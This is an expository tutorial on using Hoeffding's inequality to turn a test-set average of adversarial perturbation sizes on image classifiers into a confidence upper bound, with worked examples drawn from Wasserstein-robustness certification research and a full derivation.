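# Bounding the expected size of an adversarial attack from a test-set average with Hoeffding's inequality

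## What the average attack size measures and why a test-set figure is not enough

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning model, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples use images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" beside one that looks the same but that the network labels "turtle". An attack is a procedure that searches for such changes. The size of the changes it finds is a common measure of how fragile a model is, because a model is easier to fool when a smaller change is enough to cause an error.

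Researchers run an attack on a finite set of test images and report the average size of the changes it makes. This figure only estimates the average over every image the model might receive. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent random quantities that all lie in a known interval, converts the estimate into an upper bound on the wider average with a stated confidence. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, used it at 99% confidence to compare an undefended image classifier under attack with models that had provable accuracy guarantees.

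### The size of a single attack

For an input x, Adv(x) is what the attack returns. An image is a list of pixel intensities, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attack size is the ℓ2 norm of the difference, ‖Adv(x) − x‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in intensity. On this scale, changing only one greyscale pixel, from black to white, has size 1. Changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each also has size 1, because 100 × 0.01 = 1. Size can also be measured by the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any one of them, but Carlini and Wagner remark that no measure matches human perception perfectly. X_i is the attack size for test input i.

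The size of an attack depends on the attack method as well as the model. The minimal perturbation, which is the smallest change that makes the model err on a given input, depends only on the model and the input. For a two-class linear classifier that classifies x by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the size of the minimal perturbation is the distance from x to the decision boundary, |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

For a deep network there is no such formula, so the attack has to search. The ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner uses gradient descent to minimise the squared attack size plus a constant c times a penalty, which falls to zero once the network assigns the attacker's target label. When c is too small, the search rarely succeeds. When c is too large, the search moves quickly to the target label but ends with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore choose c by binary search, and they restart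 the descent from several random points near the image in case it gets stuck. The result is still not guaranteed to be the smallest possible change. Any successful attack is at least as large as the minimal perturbation, so attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness.

### Averaging over inputs

The population is the probability distribution from which inputs are drawn, and the test set is a sample of n inputs from it. For a fixed attack and model, the expected attack size μ is the mean attack size over the population. The test-set average is the mean of X_1 to X_n, the attack sizes on the n test inputs.

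Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined a classifier's robustness as the mean size of its minimal perturbations over the data distribution, which is a population quantity. They estimated it by running a search on each training image and averaging the sizes of the perturbations it found. For a linear classifier that separated handwritten 4s from 5s, the average was 0.08 on images rescaled to have norm 1. The average distance from one of those images to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so changing the classifier's output typically took a much smaller change than turning the image into the other digit. According to a footnote, the search gives only an upper bound on each minimal perturbation. The paper has no similar caveat about using 2,000 training images to estimate a mean over the whole distribution, which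 is harder to justify because the classifier was trained on those images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also defined robustness as an expectation over the data distribution, but they divided each attack size by the norm of the image to get a relative size. They then averaged over test images. The average was 0.023 for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.0019 for the network GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They gave no interval for either figure. This hardly mattered for their purpose, which was to show that their attack finds smaller changes than an older single-step method. The older method averaged 0.12 on the same CIFAR-10 network, about five times as much, and sampling error does not produce a difference that large.

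The average also depends on which inputs it includes. When Carlini and Wagner compared several versions of the penalty term on images of handwritten digits, they averaged over only the successful attacks wherever some attacks failed. In the setting where the attacker must reach the hardest wrong label, one version had a mean size of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, while another had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. The first version's mean was low because it covered only the easy images on which the attack worked. The expected attack size μ avoids this problem because it includes every input, with a size of zero for any input the attacker leaves alone.

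### A cap on every input and a cap on the average

Two natural ways to limit an attacker are to cap the size of every change, or to cap only the average size, which lets the attacker change some inputs more than others.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) defines a measure for each kind of cap on an attack. For a cap b on the change to every input, the measure is adversarial risk, the probability that a random input has a mistake of the model within distance b. For a cap on the average change, it is target-error robustness, the smallest expected change that raises the model's error rate to a chosen value ρ. The proof also shows that an attacker can achieve this minimum by picking a distance, attacking every input that has a mistake within it, and leaving the rest untouched. Each fooled input adds the same amount to the error rate, so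 the attacker does best by choosing the inputs that need the smallest changes.

Kumar and colleagues build their attacker on this principle. For each test image they first run the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the convention that a failed attack returns the original image. Call the result CW(x). The strategic attacker then applies a threshold γ:

- if ‖CW(x) − x‖₂ < γ, it returns CW(x);
- otherwise it returns x unchanged, at a cost of zero.

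When γ is low, the attacker alters only the most vulnerable images. As γ rises, the attacker fools more images and the average attack size increases. Kumar and colleagues vary γ to produce a curve relating the accuracy that the undefended model retains to the average attack size.

An invented example shows how much the choice of limit matters. Suppose a classifier labels all n = 10,000 images of a test set correctly before the attack. The minimal perturbation is 0.1 for 40% of the images, 0.2 for 30%, 0.4 for 20% and 0.8 for the remaining 10%. Suppose also that the attack finds the minimal perturbation every time. The attacker's threshold is γ = 0.5, so it gives up on the last group and pays nothing for it. The test-set average is

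0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18,

and for this price the attacker fools 90% of the images. Other thresholds would have given other points on the curve:

| Threshold γ | Images fooled | Accuracy left | Test-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 40% | 60% | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 0.26 |

Fooling the last tenth of the images would add 0.08 to the average perturbation, nearly a third of the average needed to fool every image. An attacker limited to 0.18 on each image can fool only the images with a minimal perturbation of 0.1, which leaves the model with 60% accuracy instead of 10%. A limit of 0.18 therefore means little unless it is clear whether it applies to the average or to each image.

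The figure of 0.18 can be checked against a formula that Mahloujifar and colleagues prove. If a share ρ of all inputs lies within distance ℓ of a mistake, then the smallest expected change that brings the error rate to ρ is ρℓ minus the area under the adversarial risk between 0 and ℓ. If we treat the 10,000 images as the whole population and set ℓ = 0.5, then ρ = 0.9. The adversarial risk is zero below 0.1, then 0.4 up to 0.2, 0.7 up to 0.4 and 0.9 up to 0.5. The area is 0.04 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.27, and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.27 is again 0.18, which is therefore the smallest average change that any attacker could use to reach 90% error on these images.

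In the example, the person reporting the result accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.01. This is the chance, over the draw of the test set, that the reported upper bound lies below the true μ, so the confidence is 99%.

### From attack size to Wasserstein distance

Kumar and colleagues needed the expected attack size because their guarantees concern whole distributions of data. They treat an attack as replacing one distribution, D, with another, D̃. A draw from D is a clean image x with its correct label y, and a draw from D̃ is the attacked image Adv(x) with the same label. They measure the gap between the two with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

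The exact definition of the Wasserstein distance W(D, D̃) uses pairings. A pairing of D and D̃ is a rule for drawing two labelled images together so that the first, taken alone, follows D and the second follows D̃. Many pairings are possible, and each has an average distance between its two labelled images. W(D, D̃) is the smallest average that any pairing achieves. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two labelled images as the ℓ2 distance if the labels agree and infinity if they differ. A shift with a finite Wasserstein distance can therefore change the images but not their labels.

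An attack comes with a pairing of its own. Draw (x, y) from D and pair it with (Adv(x), y). The first member follows D by construction. The second follows D̃, because that is how D̃ was defined. The labels agree, so the distance within each pair is ‖Adv(x) − x‖₂, and the average over all pairs is the expected attack size μ. Since W(D, D̃) is the smallest average over all pairings, it cannot exceed the average for this one:

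W(D, D̃) ≤ E‖Adv(x) − x‖₂ = μ.

The average attack size μ is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance W(D, D̃), and it can be larger than that distance. Suppose a population consists of two equally common images with the same label, at distance 1 from each other, and an attack replaces each with the other. Every attack has size 1, so μ = 1. The population is the same after the attack as before, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. An attack on a real classifier is unlikely to behave like this. An upper bound is enough for Kumar and colleagues' purpose, because any number that is at least μ is also at least W(D, D̃).

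The same pairing argument applies to the 10,000 test images, treated as a small distribution of their own. In the invented example, it shows that the distance between the clean test images and the attacked ones is at most 0.18, the test-set average. This doesn't prove anything about the population, because μ may be larger than 0.18.

### Why the error must be on the high side

An estimate of μ can be too high or too low, and the two errors are not equally bad for the comparison that Kumar and colleagues make. They plot accuracy against the attack budget, which is a limit on the Wasserstein distance. Solid lines show the certified accuracy of their protected models, a lower bound backed by a certificate (a proved statement covering every attack within the budget). A dashed line shows the accuracy that the undefended model retains under the strategic attacker. The solid lines lie well above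 the dashed one, and Kumar and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their guarantees have real content, since a guarantee would look rather pointless if an undefended model did better under attack.

Each point on the dashed line means that some shift within that budget reduces the undefended model to that accuracy. In the invented example, a budget of 0.18 would be enough to reduce accuracy to 10%. Now suppose the four groups make up 39.5%, 30%, 20.5% and 10% of the population, instead of the 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the test set. A sample of 10,000 images could easily be off by that much. The expected attack size is then 0.0395 + 0.06 + 0.082 = 0.1815. The attack still reduces accuracy to 10%, but it exceeds the budget of 0.18 shown on the graph. The graph would make the undefended model look weaker than the evidence supports, and the protected models look better by comparison.

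Overestimating the average attack size moves the point to the right, where the certified accuracy is lower. The undefended model is then compared with a lower guarantee than it would be at its true position, so the gap between them shrinks. If a gap remains, the conclusion still holds. A single number that is unlikely to be too low is therefore more useful here than a two-sided estimate such as "0.18, give or take a little".

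A weak attack also makes the undefended model look more robust than it is. When the Carlini–Wagner search returns a change larger than the minimal perturbation, the strategic attacker either uses a larger change than necessary or skips an image it could have attacked within its size limit. Sampling error can go in either direction. It makes the average attack size too low in roughly half of all test sets, so a margin is added to the test-set average to guard against this. The margin covers only the attack size on the horizontal axis. The accuracy on the vertical axis also comes from the test set and has its own sampling error.

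### The change between 2022 and 2023

In the first public version of this work, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues used the same strategic attacker with the same strict threshold, but plotted the undefended model's accuracy against the average attack size over the test images without adding a margin. They conceded in a parenthesis that this average was, strictly speaking, a bound on the distance between the finite test distribution and its attacked version.

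The concession was more awkward than its place in a parenthesis suggests, because the certified accuracies in the same graph held for the whole population. Kumar and colleagues had also estimated the protected models' clean accuracy from samples, but they used a lower confidence bound, usually at 99.9%, and their theorem extended it to every shifted distribution within the budget. The graph therefore compared a curve that covered all images from the source with one that covered only a particular set of them.

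The version published at ICLR in 2023 corrected this. Kumar and colleagues still compute the average attack size on the test set, but they then use Hoeffding's inequality to get an upper bound on the population expectation with 99% confidence, and they plot the undefended model's accuracy against that bound. By the pairing inequality, it also bounds the Wasserstein distance with the same confidence. They describe this as one of two ways to keep a shift within a budget. The other is to construct the shift so that its expected size is known in advance. They draw the same conclusion about the gap between the curves in both versions. With thousands of test images, the added margin is small and unlikely to overturn a large gap, so the correction probably changed the results very little, but it did give the horizontal axis the same meaning for both curves.

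## Fixing the quantity and its range before looking at the data

Adding a margin to a test-set average gives a valid upper bound only if attack sizes have a known limit. Suppose one input in a million needs a change of size one million, and the attack makes it. These inputs add 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 to the expected attack size μ. A test set of 10,000 inputs contains none of them with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, which is about 99%. If the other attacks average 0.18, as in the earlier example, then μ is about 1.18, but about 99 test sets in 100 have an average close to 0.18. The sample standard deviation doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is computed from the same test set, without the rare inputs.

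A margin of 1 would cover this case but not a rare size of one billion, which adds 1,000 to μ and is just as easy to miss. No fixed margin is large enough for every such case.

A known limit on the attack size removes the problem by restricting how much a missed group can add to μ. If a test set of 10,000 has at least a 1% chance of missing a group entirely, that group makes up at most 0.046% of the population. It can then add at most 0.00023 to μ if no attack size can exceed 0.5, or 0.026 if the limit is 55.4. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is also proportional to the range R.

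### The impossibility result

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that no cleverer method can avoid the difficulty. Their result concerns a family of distributions, any of which might have produced the data. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, give its three conditions:

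- every distribution in the family has a finite mean;
- for every real number m, some distribution in the family has mean m;
- any mixture of two distributions in the family is also in the family.

Under these conditions, if a procedure produces a confidence set that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, whichever member of the family the data come from, the set also contains any other number with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if the true mean is 0.18, a 99% confidence set would have to include 1,000 at least 99% of the time, and likewise −1,000. Neither collecting more data nor using the data to decide when to stop sampling would help.

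Attack sizes fail the second condition because they are never negative, so no distribution of them has a mean of −1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for outcomes with no upper or lower limit. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, tries to rule out upper bounds for non-negative variables but restates the original conditions, including the one that requires negative means.

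The gap is easy to close, because an upper bound can fail only when the true mean is larger than it. Suppose a procedure turned n attack sizes into a number U that was at least the true mean in 99% of test sets, for every distribution of non-negative sizes. The following steps show that U is useless:

1. Let F be the actual distribution of attack sizes, with mean 0.18, and pick any larger number, such as 1,000.
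2. Build a second distribution G by drawing from F but, with a small probability π, replacing the draw with a huge value. Choose the huge value so that the mean of G is exactly 1,000.
3. The procedure has to work for G too, so U is at least 1,000 in 99% or more of the test sets drawn from G.
4. A test set from G contains no replaced value with probability (1 − π)^n, and it then looks exactly like a test set from F. As π shrinks towards zero, this probability approaches 1.
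5. U must therefore be at least 1,000 in 99% or more of the test sets drawn from F as well.

The number 1,000 was arbitrary, so U has to be infinite in at least 99% of test sets.

The same obstacle arises in statistical model checking, which estimates the expected reward of a probabilistic system by simulating it many times. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) consider non-negative rewards that may have no upper limit. They state that no statistical method can estimate the mean of such rewards to a chosen accuracy with a finite-sample guarantee. They therefore use knowledge of the system's structure to find a bounded range before applying a statistical method.

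We can bound μ from below without knowing the quantity's range, as long as the quantity is non-negative. By Markov's inequality, the test-set average then exceeds 100 times its expected value with probability at most 1%. If the average is 0.18, we can therefore say with 99% confidence that μ is at least 0.0018. This bound is very weak, and the comparison that Kumar and colleagues make needs an upper bound.

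Other assumptions could replace a known range, but a range is more practical because the attack's own rules often provide one. Jain and colleagues assume known limits for a similar reason, since one can be certain of them in more settings. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists methods that rely instead on a known limit on the variance, or on a condition that keeps very large values rare enough. It is hard to see how anyone would know the variance of the attack sizes on a deep network before running the attack, and Chen notes that the data cannot provide an upper bound on it either. A known range also violates the theorem's second condition, because a distribution confined to [0, 0.5] cannot have a mean of 1,000.

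In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) use measurements on n inputs to bound the difference between a model's expected losses under two attacks. Their theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and a known number M₂, and the part of the bound that allows for sampling error is proportional to M₂. They note in a footnote that cross-entropy, a common training loss, has no upper limit. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, satisfies the assumption.

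### Where a range can come from

A range is legitimate if someone who had never seen the test set could work it out from the input format and the rules of the attack. It does not have to be the narrowest possible. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) proves, for a different bound on the mean, that replacing the true set of possible values with a larger set can only loosen the bound. The same is true of Hoeffding's inequality, so a range that is wider than necessary still gives a valid bound, but one that is too narrow can make the bound false.

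The input domain limits the size of an attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. For any attack, if all these values lie between 0 and 1 before and after it, none can change by more than 1, so the attack size is at most √3072 ≈ 55.4. This limit is very loose, because every value would have to change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 to reach it. For greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, the limit is √784 = 28.

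The limit is 255 times as large on a scale from 0 to 255 as on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 14,100 for CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a relative size, dividing by the norm of the image. This can become very large for a nearly black image, whose norm is close to zero. If the only non-zero colour value in a CIFAR-10 image is 1/255, the relative size can also reach about 14,100, and for a completely black image it is undefined.

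Many attacks project the change back into a ball of fixed radius after each step, so the attack size cannot exceed the radius. Dai and colleagues use a radius of 0.5 for their ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR images. Kumar and colleagues do the same in a separate experiment on poisoned training data, with the radius set to the Wasserstein budget. Every change in that experiment is within the budget, so the average is too, and no estimate is necessary. An estimate is useful only when many changes are much smaller than the radius.

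A limit on another measure of size can also be converted into an ℓ2 limit. If an attack may change each colour value by at most 12/255, its ℓ2 size on CIFAR-10 is at most √3072 × 12/255 ≈ 2.6.

The strategic attacker that Kumar and colleagues use against the undefended model only makes changes smaller than a threshold γ, so every attack size is in [0, γ], however badly the underlying search behaves. Each point on the curve of accuracy against average attack size uses a different γ, so the points have different margins even though they come from the same test images.

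Kumar and colleagues do not state a range for this baseline attack. The interval [0, γ] follows from their rule, but we can only infer that they used it. The full pixel range would also have been valid, but for γ = 0.5 it would have made the margin about 110 times as large and moved the dashed line much further to the right. The interval [0, γ] would be wrong for another attack they describe, which has a fixed expected size but allows individual changes to exceed γ.

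**A cap on edits or queries.** Some researchers measure an attack by how many pixels or words it alters, or by how many times it queries the model. If the attack stops after k edits or k queries, that count is in [0, k]. A cap on edits also limits the ℓ2 size, because altering k colour values in [0, 1] produces a change of size at most √k, but a cap on queries does not, since a single query can test a very large change. Budde and colleagues find some of their ranges by similar reasoning. A simulation limited to c steps passes through at most c + 1 states, so its total reward is at most c + 1 times the highest reward of any state, which can usually be found from the description of the system without any simulation.

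### The range min(2, 1/γ)

Kumar and colleagues do state a range for the attack on their own protected models. These models add random noise to each input before classifying it, so a larger change only makes an error more likely, and there is no single size at which an attack starts to succeed. Kumar and colleagues therefore run a gradient-based attack at sixteen sizes, from 1/8 to 2 in steps of 1/8, and estimate the model's error rate at each size from 100 draws of the noise.

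The gain at size e is the error rate after the attack minus the error rate on the unattacked input. The attacker chooses the largest size at which

gain / e > γ,

and leaves the input unchanged if no size meets this condition. Here γ is a price in reverse: it is the least increase in error that the attacker will accept per unit of size, so a higher γ means fewer and smaller attacks, the opposite of its effect in the baseline attack.

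Suppose the model has an error rate of 0.1 on some unattacked input. To keep the example short, consider only four of the sixteen sizes:

| Size e | Error rate after attack | Gain | Gain / e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With γ = 0.5, the attacker chooses a size of 1.5, the largest with a ratio above 0.5. With γ = 0.65, the attacker chooses 1.0.

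Let e* be the chosen size, with e* = 0 if the attacker leaves the input alone. Kumar and colleagues use the bound 0 ≤ e* ≤ min(2, 1/γ). The list of sizes ends at 2, so e* cannot be larger than 2. If the attacker changes the input, then gain / e* > γ, so e* < gain / γ. The gain is a difference between two error rates, so it is at most 1, and e* is therefore less than 1/γ.

This argument still holds when the error rates are estimated from only 100 noise draws. The attacker applies the rule to the estimated gain, which is a difference between two fractions and so also cannot exceed 1.

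The range is 2 for γ up to 0.5 and shrinks above that. At γ = 4 the formula gives 0.25, but the inequality is strict and the only listed size below 0.25 is 0.125, so a range of 0.125 would also be valid. At γ = 8 or more the attacker never changes anything. The narrower range helps because Kumar and colleagues evaluate this attack on only 10% of each dataset, and the margin is larger for smaller samples.

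They average e* itself, although the change that the gradient attack finds at size e* may be smaller than e*. This substitution is safe because the mean of e* is at least μ, so any upper bound on that mean is also an upper bound on μ.

### Why the largest observed size is not a range

Hoeffding's inequality requires an interval that contains every possible attack size, including sizes on inputs outside the test set. When no rule limits the attack size, the largest of X_1 to X_n may therefore be too small to use as the upper end of the interval. In the example with one input in a million, the largest observed size would usually be below 1, while the largest possible size is one million.

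The mistake can matter even when the sizes have a modest limit. Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 has no threshold. On almost all inputs its sizes are at most 0.4 and average 0.18, but on 0.02% of inputs its size is 50. Those rare inputs raise μ to about 0.19. A test set of 10,000 contains none of them with probability 0.9998^10,000, or about 13.5%. The largest observed size is then 0.4, which gives a 99% Hoeffding margin of about 0.006 and a reported bound of about 0.186, below μ. The chance of a false bound is therefore about 13%, although the stated failure probability is 1%.

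Multiplying the observed maximum by a safety factor does not solve the problem in general. According to Chen's notes, under the assumptions of Bahadur and Savage, no upper limit computed from data has any guaranteed chance of being correct for the top of a distribution's support. A researcher can still use a separate set of images to choose a sensible cap, provided that the attack then enforces it on the test images. It also helps to check that every observed size falls inside the claimed range. A size outside it proves that the range is wrong, often because of a mistake in the pixel scale, but the range can still be wrong even if every observed size falls inside it.

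### Clipping the sizes

Clipping the data, by recording min(X_i, c) instead of X_i for some chosen cap c, does not solve the problem either. The clipped sizes lie in [0, c], so Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound on their mean. But that mean is usually smaller than μ, and an upper bound on a smaller quantity need not be an upper bound on μ. With c = 1, the rare inputs that added 1 to the mean in the opening example add only 0.000001 to the clipped mean.

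In the earlier invented example, an attack on every image has an average size of 0.26 and leaves the model with no accuracy. Clipping the recorded sizes at 0.5 reduces the size for the last tenth of the images from 0.8 to 0.5 and lowers the average to 0.23. A graph would then show accuracy falling to zero at a budget of 0.23, but no attacker could achieve this with that budget. The easier images use 0.18, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to fool another 6.25% of the images at 0.8 each, so the model keeps 3.75% accuracy.

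The attacker could avoid this error by changing the attack itself, shortening any change longer than 0.5 to length 0.5 before applying it. The average would again be 0.23, but it would now be the true average size of the new attack. The accuracy must also be measured under the new attack. In the example it is 10%, because a change of 0.5 is too small to fool the model on the hardest images. The threshold rule reaches the same accuracy with a smaller average, 0.18, because it leaves those images unchanged.

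A bound on the clipped mean can be corrected to bound the true mean if the amount that clipping removes is limited. With pixels in [0, 1] and c = 1, clipping removes at most 54.4 from the size of each CIFAR-10 attack. If none of the 10,000 observed sizes exceeds 1, then with 99% confidence at most 0.046% of the population does, and adding 0.00046 × 54.4 ≈ 0.025 to the bound on the clipped mean accounts for the loss. Either the 0.046% limit or the bound on the clipped mean can fail, so their failure probabilities must add up to no more than δ. The correction still relies on the known maximum size of 55.4. Budde and colleagues likewise ignore very large rewards only where the structure of the system guarantees that the resulting error is small. They can prove that such a cut-off exists for every finite system of the type they study, but the cut-off from their proof is too large to be practical,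 so they recommend reporting a guaranteed lower bound instead.

### Failed attacks

An attack sometimes finds no change that fools the model. How to record that failure depends on whether the average is meant to measure how much the attacker changes the inputs or how easily the model is fooled.

When the attacker gives up on an image, the perturbation size should be recorded as zero, because the attacker returns the original image. The same applies to an image that the model already misclassifies, which the attacker of Kumar and colleagues can leave unchanged without using any of the perturbation budget. With these zeros included, μ remains a valid bound on the Wasserstein distance, because the unchanged images are part of the attacked distribution.

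The average means little without the accuracy, though. Suppose every image has a minimal perturbation of 0.4. A strong attack that always finds it has an average size of 0.4 and leaves 0% accuracy. A weak attack that fails on half of the images has an average of 0.2, because each failure counts as zero, and leaves 50% accuracy. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the weak attack showed the model to be twice as fragile.

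To keep the average an upper bound on the mean minimal perturbation, we must count each failed search as the largest value that the minimal perturbation could have. Counting it as zero would be wrong, because a failure shows only that this search found no successful change. On CIFAR-10 the largest value is 55.4, assuming that the model does not give every possible image the same label, which would make every attack fail. In the example above, the weak attack then gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.9, a valid but almost useless bound. Even a failure rate of 1% would give 0.95, more than twice the true value of 0.4.

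The two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack that targeted the hardest wrong label on handwritten digits show how much the choice matters. An attack on these images can have a size of at most 28.

| Treatment of failures | Version with 18% success | Version with 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.93 | 6.03 |
| Counted as 0 | 0.53 | 6.03 |
| Counted as 28 | 23.5 | 6.03 |

For both versions, only the last row gives an upper bound on the average size of the smallest change that reaches the target label on these images. It also ranks the two versions in the opposite order.

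A researcher can often replace the maximum with something smaller. If another attack succeeds on the image, the size of its change is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. The distance to any other valid image is also an upper bound if the model gives that image a different label that is wrong for the original. Such an image is usually easy to find in a separate dataset, and its distance will normally be well below 55.4. The researcher must choose the fallback rule before looking at the test results, and the range must cover the values that the rule can produce.

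## Computing the bound with Hoeffding's inequality

Once a researcher has fixed the range R, the bound takes one line to compute. If the n test inputs are independent draws from the population and every possible attack size lies in an interval of length R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ test-set average + R √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last term is the margin. In the invented example, R = 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. Since ln(100) ≈ 4.605, the square root is √(4.605 / 20,000) ≈ 0.01517 and the margin is 0.5 × 0.01517 ≈ 0.0076. Adding it to the test-set average of 0.18 gives an upper bound of 0.1876. This would have been enough in the earlier case where the population differed slightly from the test set and μ was 0.1815.

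The margin doesn't depend on the observed attack sizes, so a researcher can work it out before running the attack.

Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963). The derivation below adapts the one in the lecture notes *Hoeffding's Inequality* (Scott and Zimmer, 2014).

### The derivation

The reported bound is false when the test-set average falls short of μ by more than the margin. We therefore need to bound the probability that the average falls short by at least t, for any t > 0. Let Y_i = μ − X_i be the shortfall on test input i. Each Y_i has mean zero, because each test input comes from the population, and lies in an interval of length R, because X_i does. The average falls short by at least t exactly when Y_1 + … + Y_n ≥ nt.

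The first tool is Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity U is at least a with probability at most E[U]/a. Applied directly to the test-set average, it gave only the very weak lower bound on μ in the previous section. It becomes much stronger when we apply it to an exponential. For any positive number s, the sum of the Y_i is at least nt exactly when e^(s × sum) is at least e^(snt), so

P(Y_1 + … + Y_n ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−snt) × E[e^(s(Y_1 + … + Y_n))].

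The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. When the Y_i are independent, the expectation of that product is the product of the expectations:

E[e^(s(Y_1 + … + Y_n))] = E[e^(sY_1)] × … × E[e^(sY_n)].

This is the only step that uses independence. It requires that the test inputs are independent of each other and that nobody used them to choose the model or the attack. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the same condition for treating a model's errors on a dataset as independent.

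Hoeffding's lemma deals with the separate factors. Suppose that V has mean zero and always lies between a and b, where b − a = R. Then for every positive s,

E[e^(sV)] ≤ e^(s²R²/8).

To prove this, note that the graph of e^(sv) curves upwards, so between a and b it lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints. Replacing the curve with the line can only increase the expectation. The expectation of a straight-line function depends only on the mean of V, which is zero, and this gives

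E[e^(sV)] ≤ p e^(sa) + (1 − p) e^(sb), with p = b/R.

The right-hand side is the exact value for a variable that equals a with probability p and b otherwise, so the worst case is a variable that takes only these two extreme values.

It remains to show that the right-hand side is at most e^(s²R²/8). With u = sR, its logarithm is

φ(u) = (p − 1)u + ln(p + (1 − p)e^u).

Both φ and its first derivative are zero at u = 0, so by Taylor's theorem φ(u) is u²/2 times the second derivative of φ at some point between 0 and u. That second derivative has the form AB/(A + B)², where A = p and B is (1 − p) times an exponential. It can't exceed 1/4, because 4AB ≤ (A + B)² for any two numbers. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also uses this inequality at this point. So φ(u) ≤ u²/8 = s²R²/8, which proves the lemma.

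The proof uses R only in the lemma, so a range that is too narrow breaks the proof at that step. Only the length of the interval matters, so sizes between 3 and 3.5 would give the same margin as sizes between 0 and 0.5.

Applying the lemma to all n factors gives

P(μ − average ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt + ns²R²/8).

This is true for every positive s, so we can pick the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. The exponent is a parabola in s with its minimum at s = 4t/R², and substituting this value gives

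P(μ − average ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²/R²).

The choice of s is valid because it depends on t and R but not on the data. It also greatly affects the bound. In the invented example, with t equal to the margin, the best s is about 0.12 and limits the failure probability to 1%. Half that value gives a limit of 3.2%, and twice that value gives a useless limit of 100%.

The last step turns this into a confidence bound. Setting e^(−2nt²/R²) equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nt²/R² = ln(1/δ), so

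t = R √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With this t, the probability that μ is at least t above the test-set average is at most δ.

Scott and Zimmer also derive Chebyshev's inequality, which comes from applying Markov's inequality to a square instead of an exponential. It also gives a valid margin, but a larger one. Attack sizes between 0 and 0.5 have a standard deviation of at most 0.25, so for 10,000 inputs Chebyshev's inequality gives a 99% margin of 0.025, more than three times Hoeffding's. The gap widens at higher confidence. For a failure probability of one in a million, the Chebyshev margin is 2.5, five times the whole range, while Hoeffding's is 0.013.

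### Ranges that differ between inputs

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* states the theorem in a more general form, in which each variable has its own interval from a_i to b_i. The sum of the squared interval lengths then replaces nR². A researcher whose attack has a different cap for each image might be tempted to use this form. For example, if an attack on CIFAR-10 may change each image by at most 10% of that image's norm, dark images have small caps, and using each test image's own cap would make the margin smaller.

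The theorem doesn't allow this, because it requires the limits to be known constants. X_i is the attack size on a randomly drawn image, so its interval has to cover the attack size for every image we could have drawn, including a completely white one. The correct range is 10% of the largest possible norm, or about 5.5, for every i.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Many textbooks give a version of the formula that limits errors in both directions, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The same proof applied to X_i − μ shows that the average is too high by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²/R²), the same limit as for a shortfall. The probability of either error is at most the sum of the two limits, 2e^(−2nt²/R²). MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives both the one-sided and two-sided forms and derives the two-sided form this way. Setting this sum equal to δ produces ln(2/δ).

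An upper bound on μ is false only if the test-set average falls below μ by more than the margin, so the comparison Kumar and colleagues make needs only the one-sided form. The two-sided form gives a slightly larger margin, 0.0081 instead of 0.0076 in the invented example. Someone who uses it by mistake still has a valid upper bound and can claim 99.5% confidence for it.

### How large the margin is

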